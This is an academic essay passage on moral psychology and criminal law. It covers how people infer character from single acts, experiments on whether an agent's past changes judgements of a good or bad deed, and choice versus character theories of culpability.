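In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) still rely on Cushman's experiments for the claim that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on the agent's mind. They add that a bad outcome can also change what people think the agent intended.

The stories include no information about what Jenny is usually like, so people can evidently judge how wrong an act was from what the agent believed and wanted at the time, as Hurka would expect. But readers may also have inferred that Jenny has a bad character from her desire to burn a classmate's hand.

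### What one act can reveal

People sometimes infer a trait from one striking act, and they can be right to do so. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an act should change our opinion of someone. We start with how common the trait is, then compare how often people with and without it would do such a thing.

Suppose that 20 percent of people are reliably generous and give to a street collector on 60 percent of occasions, while everyone else gives on 10 percent. Consider 1,000 strangers, of whom 200 are generous and 800 are not:

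- On one occasion, 120 of the generous people and 80 of the others give. So if you see a stranger give once, the probability that she is generous rises from 20 percent to 120 out of 200, or 60 percent.
- If gifts are independent, 72 of the generous people and 8 of the others give on two occasions out of two. If you see her give twice, the probability is 72 out of 80, or 90 percent.
- Now suppose that the collector is very hard to refuse, so that 90 percent of generous people give and 70 percent of the others do too. Then 180 generous people and 560 others give, and one gift raises the probability only to 180 out of 740, or about 24 percent.

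The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much more likely a generous person is to do the act than anyone else is. The second calculation also assumes that the two gifts have no common cause apart from her character. If she gave twice on the same afternoon because she had just had good news, the second gift would be weaker evidence of generosity.

The answer also depends on what we knew beforehand. A neighbour who had watched Ines ignore people for years might have put the chance that she was kind at 1 percent. If a kind person would have driven the sick woman to hospital 60 percent of the time and anyone else 10 percent, the drive should raise his estimate only to about 6 percent. A stranger who started at 20 percent should end at 60 percent. Both saw the same act, done from the same concern, so the percentages measure how confident each should be that Ines is kind, not how good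 the act was.

This reasoning helps explain the dissociations. Few people attack cats, so observers can infer a lot about someone who does. Uhlmann and colleagues note that people learn more from rare and extreme acts. People also learn more from bad acts than from good ones, because there are often selfish reasons for doing good. In one study, participants choosing a company executive preferred paying one candidate an extra $1 million in salary to hiring another who had asked for a $40,000 marble table.

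The amount of good someone does seems to matter much less than why they do it. Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson (2020), in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, found that giving about five times as much help hardly improved people's impression of a helper, whereas the motive clearly affected it. For example, one man volunteered at a soup kitchen because a girl he liked worked there, and it is reasonable not to think much better of him for helping ten hours a week instead of two. What an act concerns can matter too. In *Separate and unequal* (2026), participants drew stronger conclusions about character from acts about equality and property than from other moral acts.

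Psychologists often model people as Bayesian learners. For instance, Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) use such models in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* to describe how we learn how much someone minds hurting others. But people may put too much weight on a single act. In *How strongly do moral character inferences predict forecasts of the future?*, White, Norenzayan and Schaller (2020) had participants read about someone who harmed another person once, such as by hitting him at a party. In their first study, with 299 people, judgements of the offender's present character correlated at 0.91 with forecasts of his character twenty years later. The link was somewhat weaker when the offender was a small child. The harshest judges may still have expected some improvement. But people who treat one act as a guide to the next twenty years are more confident than Hartshorne and May's findings about schoolchildren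 justify.

### A rescue by a bad man

To test Hurka's claim about common sense, an experimenter has to vary a person's past actions while keeping the motive the same, but many experiments change both. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to judge drivers in everyday traffic. The driver's character, as they define it, changed these judgements by 1.16 standard deviations, while keeping or breaking the traffic rules changed them by only 0.32. But their definition includes intentions, so a driver can show good character by rushing an injured passenger to hospital and bad character by speeding while drunk.

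Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, came closer to a proper test. They told 314 people about Leonard, who sees a burning building and a child crying that her kitten is inside. He runs in "without thinking and completely on impulse" and saves the kitten. Some participants knew nothing else about him, while others first read that he had raped and assaulted seven women. Participants rated how morally good the rescue was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.92 among those who knew nothing else about Leonard and 5.37 among those who knew about his crimes, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

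Suspicion about the rapist's motives does not fully explain the difference. Protzko and Schooler asked about his motives, and 84 percent of those who had read about his crimes said he had no ulterior one. Excluding the participants who suspected one reduced the difference to 0.27. The difference also persisted in another experiment, where participants had space to comment and so could condemn the man without rating the rescue lower. Those who commented often wrote that his past and his present act were separate and should not affect each other, and Hurka would agree.

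A larger study, with 1,512 people, included milder offences. Participants read that a man called Matt talked in the theatre, made a rude gesture behind people's backs, sold drugs to adults, left his spouse for losing a job, or was a serial rapist. A comparison group read nothing about his past. Matt then did one of four good things:

| What Matt did | Average rating out of 7 | Did a worse past lower the rating? |
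|---|---|---|
| Gave a homeless man his only change, a penny | 3.78 | Yes |
| Held a door open for an elderly woman | 5.48 | Yes |
| Chased a thief and recovered a woman's purse | 6.07 | Yes |
| Pulled a child out of the way of a car | 6.43 | Not reliably |

Talking in the theatre made no difference to any of the ratings. The rescue of the child may have been so clearly good that nothing could make it seem worse, but its ratings were also so close to the top of the scale that a small effect would be hard to detect. Some participants did suspect a bad motive in their comments, including one who predicted that the rapist would keep the purse.

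In a follow-up with 1,500 people, someone who had divorced a spouse because the spouse lost a job was rated 6.08 for chasing the thief. Someone known only to have brown hair was rated 6.28, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. Telling participants that a computer had picked the fact at random made no difference, so they were probably not just assuming that they were supposed to use it.

In one experiment, a good past did not excuse a bad act. Protzko and Schooler told 206 people that a man had broken a child's arm, either by accident or by shoving the child in anger when nobody was around. Whether he was a volunteer at a homeless shelter, a rapist or a stranger made no significant difference to how immoral or blameworthy they thought he was for what he did. They did think the volunteer was less likely to shove a child again. But only about 34 people read each version, so the study could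 easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the kitten experiment.

These results count somewhat against Hurka, because many people apparently give a good act less credit when a bad person does it. They count at least as much against Aristotle's strict view. The rapist's rescue still scored above 5, the point labelled "Morally good", although nobody could think it came from a firm and virtuous character. If people judged acts mainly by character, the volunteer's good record should also have made his shove seem less bad.

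The experiments are also an imperfect test of Hurka's claim, because participants are never told what Leonard wanted. Protzko and Schooler say they held his intentions constant, but a man who acts on impulse may care a great deal about the crying child or very little. Participants may accept that the rapist had no hidden motive and still assume that he cared less than an ordinary man would, which on Hurka's view would make the rescue less good. A better experiment would tell participants that both men had an equally strong desire to spare the girl, and vary only their pasts.

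Another difficulty is that people may be reluctant to rate a serial rapist highly for anything, as with Crisp's gangster. The studies with milder offences partly avoid this problem, and the divorce had only a small effect.

### The same choice at different prices

In Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, two studies of 40 people each, participants had to infer the characters of fictional "deciders" from a series of choices. Each decider could take more money and give a stranger more electric shocks, or take less money and give fewer. The good deciders required about £2.43 for each extra shock, while the bad ones required about £0.40.

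When a good and a bad decider made the same choices, participants judged the bad one slightly more harshly. Chance could more easily explain this difference in the first study (p = 0.076) than in the second (p = 0.021). Blame also rose more steeply with the number of shocks when the decider was bad.

This looks like evidence that people judge the same act differently depending on who does it, but Hurka can also explain it by how much each decider cared about the stranger's pain when he chose. Suppose both accept £5 to give one more shock, but the good one would have refused £2 and the bad one would have accepted 50p. The pain matters about six times as much to the good decider. Hurka can therefore agree that the bad decider acted worse, and treat his earlier choices only as evidence of how little he cared.

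Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the deciders' intentions from the outcomes. Their comparison of identical choices also combined harmful choices with helpful ones, so it does not directly contradict Protzko and Schooler's finding that a person's past does not affect how people judge a bad act.

### Good impulses and the true self

People also treat good and bad impulses differently. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Pizarro, Uhlmann and Peter Salovey in which participants blamed people less for acts such as attacking someone when they acted out of uncontrollable rage, but praised them no less for helping someone out of uncontrollable compassion. The difference depended on which impulses participants thought people want to have. Participants assumed that most people are glad to have kind impulses and would rather not have violent ones, so a man who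 lashes out doesn't "really" want to.

Other psychologists, including George Newman and Joshua Knobe, have argued more generally that people believe everyone has a good "true self". On this view, we tend to see a bad man's kindness as his true self coming through, and a good man's cruelty as a lapse. The 2003 study fits this idea, but Protzko and Schooler's results do not. Their participants gave the rapist less credit for his rescue, and blamed the volunteer as much as anyone for shoving the child. Perhaps people stop assuming that someone is good deep down once they hear that he has raped seven women. The volunteer made sure nobody was looking before he shoved the child, which does not sound like an uncontrollable impulse.

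The asymmetry between rage and compassion gives some support to Luvisotto and Roessler. Most people would probably excuse the gentle man whose medicine made him kick a dog, because he would clearly rather not have had the desire. But the participants in the 2003 study judged how much blame people deserved, so their answers don't settle whether such a kick is vicious.

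## Choice and character in criminal law

If the gentle man had kicked a neighbour's dog to death, a court might have had to decide whether to convict him and how severely to punish him. *The Relevance of Conduct and Character to Guilt and Punishment* (Sendor, 1996) treats these as separate questions. Under American law, a defendant is guilty if he did something the law prohibits with a culpable state of mind, such as intention. His character may be evidence of what he did, but it is not part of what makes him guilty. After a conviction, the judge can consider his character when deciding the sentence.

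Legal theorists disagree about what makes an offender culpable. Choice theorists think it is the choice to break the law, and character theorists think it is a bad trait that the crime expresses.

### A fair chance to obey

The best-known choice theory comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Character, Choice and Criminal Responsibility* (Mousourakis, 1998) explains that Hart thought the purpose of punishment is to deter people from harming others, but that justice limits whom we may punish. Punishing someone who could not help breaking the law might still deter others, but it would use him merely as a means. Hart therefore held that we may normally punish people only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. He allowed exceptions for very important social interests, provided that we recognise that we are sacrificing a principle.

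On this view, the usual excuses apply when someone lacks the capacity or a fair opportunity to obey the law. A sleepwalker cannot control what he does, and a cook who doesn't know the food is poisoned has no fair opportunity to avoid serving it. Hart also thought that excuses let people control their own lives, because someone who chooses to obey the law will not be punished for accidents. The idea of fair opportunity is still influential. In *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, Morse (2023) praises a recent book by David Brink that bases responsibility on it.

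Hart did not think an act had to be immoral to be a crime. A woman who knowingly parks illegally can deserve a fine without anyone thinking badly of her. Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, also bases culpability on choice, but he thinks punishing the guilty is good in itself, whether or not it deters anyone.

### Traits behind crimes

Character theorists include Richard Brandt, Michael Bayles and Nicola Lacey, in her 1988 book *State Punishment*. They develop Hume's idea that actions matter as signs of something lasting in a person. Some say a crime must express a settled bad disposition, and others say such a disposition must have caused it.

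On their account, an excuse blocks the inference from the act to a bad trait. Sendor imagines a hunter whose shot bounces off a boulder and hits a bystander she had no reason to think was there. Nothing she did shows that she is careless with other people's lives. Even if she is so callous that she would have fired had she seen him, she still has an excuse, because this shot does not reveal her callousness.

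The character theory also helps explain why the law distinguishes between states of mind. A man who burns down a barn to kill someone asleep inside has a worse attitude towards that person's life than one who knows someone may be there and doesn't care. A man who carelessly fails to check is less culpable still. But Mousourakis, who defends the theory, accepts that such attitudes may be short-lived. In that case they need not be traits, and Hurka could use them to compare the three men just as easily.

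### Out of character, under threat, and after abuse

Moore tests the character theory with a real killing. Richard Herrin was a Yale student with no criminal record who had generally been kind and non-violent. When his girlfriend, Bonnie Garland, tried to end their relationship, he killed her at her family's home. The jury convicted him of manslaughter instead of murder because of his extreme emotional disturbance, and he received a sentence of eight to twenty-five years. Herrin thought this was excessive given how he had otherwise lived. Moore replies that Herrin chose to kill her when he could have refrained, which was enough to make him seriously culpable. Moore argues that, under the character theory, the court should have acquitted Herrin of everything, since the killing did not come from a settled bad trait.

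Herrin may have had such a trait, perhaps a violent possessiveness, that nothing had brought out before. But if the killing is the only evidence for the trait, we seem to be inferring it because we already think him guilty.

Lacey argued in 1988 that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they do out of character. On Mousourakis's account it is fair, because every harmful act without an excuse expresses an undesirable trait, even if the act is out of character. If a man of impeccable character steals an umbrella on impulse, he is guilty, and his good record matters only for his sentence. This avoids absurd acquittals, but "character" now means little more than the fault a person shows in the act itself.

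Threats are easier for both theories. Suppose robbers holding a bank clerk's son tell her to open the safe, and she does. A choice theorist can say either that she was too frightened to refuse or that it was unfair to expect her to refuse. A character theorist can say that her act showed love for her son rather than dishonesty.

The theories disagree when the clerk is unusually timid and gives in to a threat most people would resist. According to Mousourakis, when someone breaks the law to escape death or serious injury from dangerous circumstances, English juries ask whether she had good reason to fear this and whether a reasonable person of ordinary firmness who shared her characteristics would have done the same. A timid clerk might fail such a test although she found it much harder to resist than other people would. That seems unjust if culpability depends on her own capacity to resist.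 A character theorist can explain this result more easily, because firmness is a trait and she had too little of it. A choice theorist could reply that the standard of ordinary firmness only measures how fair her opportunity to resist was. This is reasonable, but the choice theory then also needs a view about what sort of character we may expect people to have.

Robert Harris, the murderer whose parents abused him, is a harder case. His crimes expressed his callousness, so most character theorists could find him culpable however he became callous. Brandt could excuse him, because Brandt counts a trait as part of someone's character only if the person has substantial control over it. But constitutive luck makes it hard to say how much control anyone has over their traits.

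For a choice theorist, Harris's culpability depends on whether he could have refrained. Moore requires abilities such as perceiving, remembering, reasoning and feeling emotion, which someone abused as a child may well have as an adult. Clark reports in *Against Retribution* that Moore dismisses sympathy for disadvantaged offenders as "moral hallucinations". Peter Arenella, whom Sendor quotes, thinks Moore requires too little. Arenella thinks a culpable person must also be able to understand why moral rules matter, be moved by them, and do something about traits that prevent this.

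Arenella's account better explains why abuse might excuse someone. But it also has the uncomfortable implication that if Harris felt no pity at all, he may have a stronger excuse than a man who felt some pity and ignored it. Arenella can say that being unable to feel pity differs from refusing to act on it, but a court would often struggle to tell which was true of a defendant.

Perhaps neither theory can cover every case. The British philosopher Antony Duff is suspicious of attempts to find one that does, and calls the desire for a single grand theory of criminal liability "both admirable and dangerous" (Duff 2008). In *Virtue, Vice and the Criminal Law*, Duff (2012) separates two roles that virtue and vice might have. They might help to define what the criminal law should achieve, or they might be what it holds people liable for. A parliament could therefore hope that a law against drink-driving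 will make drivers more considerate, without wanting courts to convict anyone for being inconsiderate.

### Why conviction requires an act

Moore asks why courts should wait for a crime if culpability depends on bad character. If psychiatrists correctly diagnose violent traits in a sane man who has not hurt anyone, the character theory seems to allow the state to punish him. It also seems to allow the state to rearrest a violent offender the day she leaves prison, because the state has already proved that her character is bad.

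George Fletcher, an American legal scholar who defends the character theory, answers that judging character from only one deed protects privacy. The state accepts that this limit is artificial because the alternative is an unlimited inquiry into a person's moral worth. Sendor finds this unconvincing because detectives already investigate suspects' lives in depth, and judges consider an offender's whole life as soon as the trial is over. It is therefore unclear why privacy should matter so much more before the verdict than after.

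Sendor offers Fletcher the better argument that nobody can reliably identify a disposition to commit crimes until the person has committed one. But this doesn't fit the law either. If the act were only evidence of character, prosecutors should be free to present other evidence of character, and a man who had thoroughly reformed since an old robbery should be acquitted. Hume thought that repentance removes the crime, but a criminal court can still convict the reformed man and can consider his reform only in sentencing.

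Sendor's own reasons for requiring an act are mostly about the power of the state. People can usually control what they do today even if they can't control their inclinations, so making punishment depend on acts is fairer and gives them a reason to obey the law. A thief who knew that the state could imprison him again simply for being a thief by nature would have nothing to gain by giving up theft. Sendor compares a finding of guilt to a gate, because the state should not decide what a defendant's character deserves until the prosecution has proved a criminal act.

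### Character before and after the verdict

American courts restrict what jurors hear about a defendant's character. Sendor wrote in 1996 that under Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors could not begin by arguing that the defendant was a bad man and so probably committed the crime. If he introduced evidence of his good character, they could respond with evidence against it. Even then, the evidence was relevant only to whether he committed the alleged crime, not to whether he was a good person in general. Sendor, who had worked as both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, admits that lawyers on both sides sometimes broke these rules to win over the jury.

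In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 gave prosecutors more freedom to use evidence of a defendant's bad character. As passed, the Act allows them to use it if it is relevant to an important matter in dispute, which can include whether the defendant tends to commit the kind of crime in question. The judge must exclude such evidence if the defendant asks and it would make the trial too unfair. Lacey (2011), in *The resurgence of character*, sees a wider revival of character in contemporary criminal law.

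The English approach makes character more important as evidence, but it doesn't make bad character a crime. If a man has burgled six houses, that may make it more likely that he burgled a seventh, but the jury must still decide whether he did.

After the verdict, character matters in its own right. Sendor argues that this makes sense if punishment is meant to prevent crime. A judge who wants to deter or reform an offender, or to keep him away from potential victims, needs to know how likely he is to offend again. Sendor is less sure that character affects what someone *deserves*. He compares several people who have committed the same theft:

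- One has no criminal record, but the judge knows nothing else about him. He may need less deterring than a habitual thief, but Sendor thinks he deserves the same punishment for this theft.
- Another has spent years doing unpaid work for charity. The judge may feel merciful, or may set his good deeds against the theft. In the second case, what he has done reduces his punishment, not his good character as such.
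- A third has several earlier convictions and tells the court that honest work is "for chumps". Sendor thinks that he may deserve more punishment because of the harm he has done over the years and his persistence after repeated warnings, but not because he is disposed to steal.

This distinction is useful but may be too simple for the third thief. Suppose he had been caught only once but sincerely announced that he would always steal when he could. Many people would think he deserved more than a man who stole once and was ashamed. Hurka could explain this by the two men's attitudes to other people's property when they stole, if the contempt and the shame were already present. An Aristotelian would say that only the unashamed man has a settled vice.

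English sentencing law does not fit Sendor's distinction very well. The 2003 Act required judges to treat a previous conviction as making the new offence more *serious* if that was reasonable given the conviction's relevance and age. The Sentencing Act 2020 restated the rule. On its face, this goes beyond predicting what an offender will do next, though one could defend it on the ground that he ignored an earlier warning. Good character usually counts in the offender's favour, but Mousourakis notes that this depends on how serious the crime is.

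Using character in this way has risks. *Virtue's Domain* argues that American punishment already rests on a view of offenders as people of poor character, and that this has gone badly wrong. A judge who sees a theft as proof of bad character may be slower to believe that the offender can change.

### What a verdict leaves open

Because trial and sentence are separate, Herrin's jury could convict him for what he did one night without deciding what sort of man he was. Hurka's act-based view would judge a single cruel or generous act in much the same way. But courts usually ignore the motives that he thinks matter most, so a guilty verdict is closer to a judgement that an act was wrong than to a judgement that it was vicious. Sendor describes a woman who breaks the law once in her life, as a protest against injustice. She is guilty however admirable her reasons were, and some of her supporters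 will think she acted well.

Many of the reasons for the division also do not apply in private life. Someone deciding whether to lend money to a cousin does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt and cannot send him to prison. She may consider old lies that a jury would never hear about, and an envious remark that broke no law.

People who disagree about virtue can therefore support the same legal rules. An Aristotelian judge could keep a burglar's record from the jury because the jurors might wrongly convict him of another burglary. A judge who agreed with Hurka could give the same burglar a longer sentence because he was likely to break into another house.
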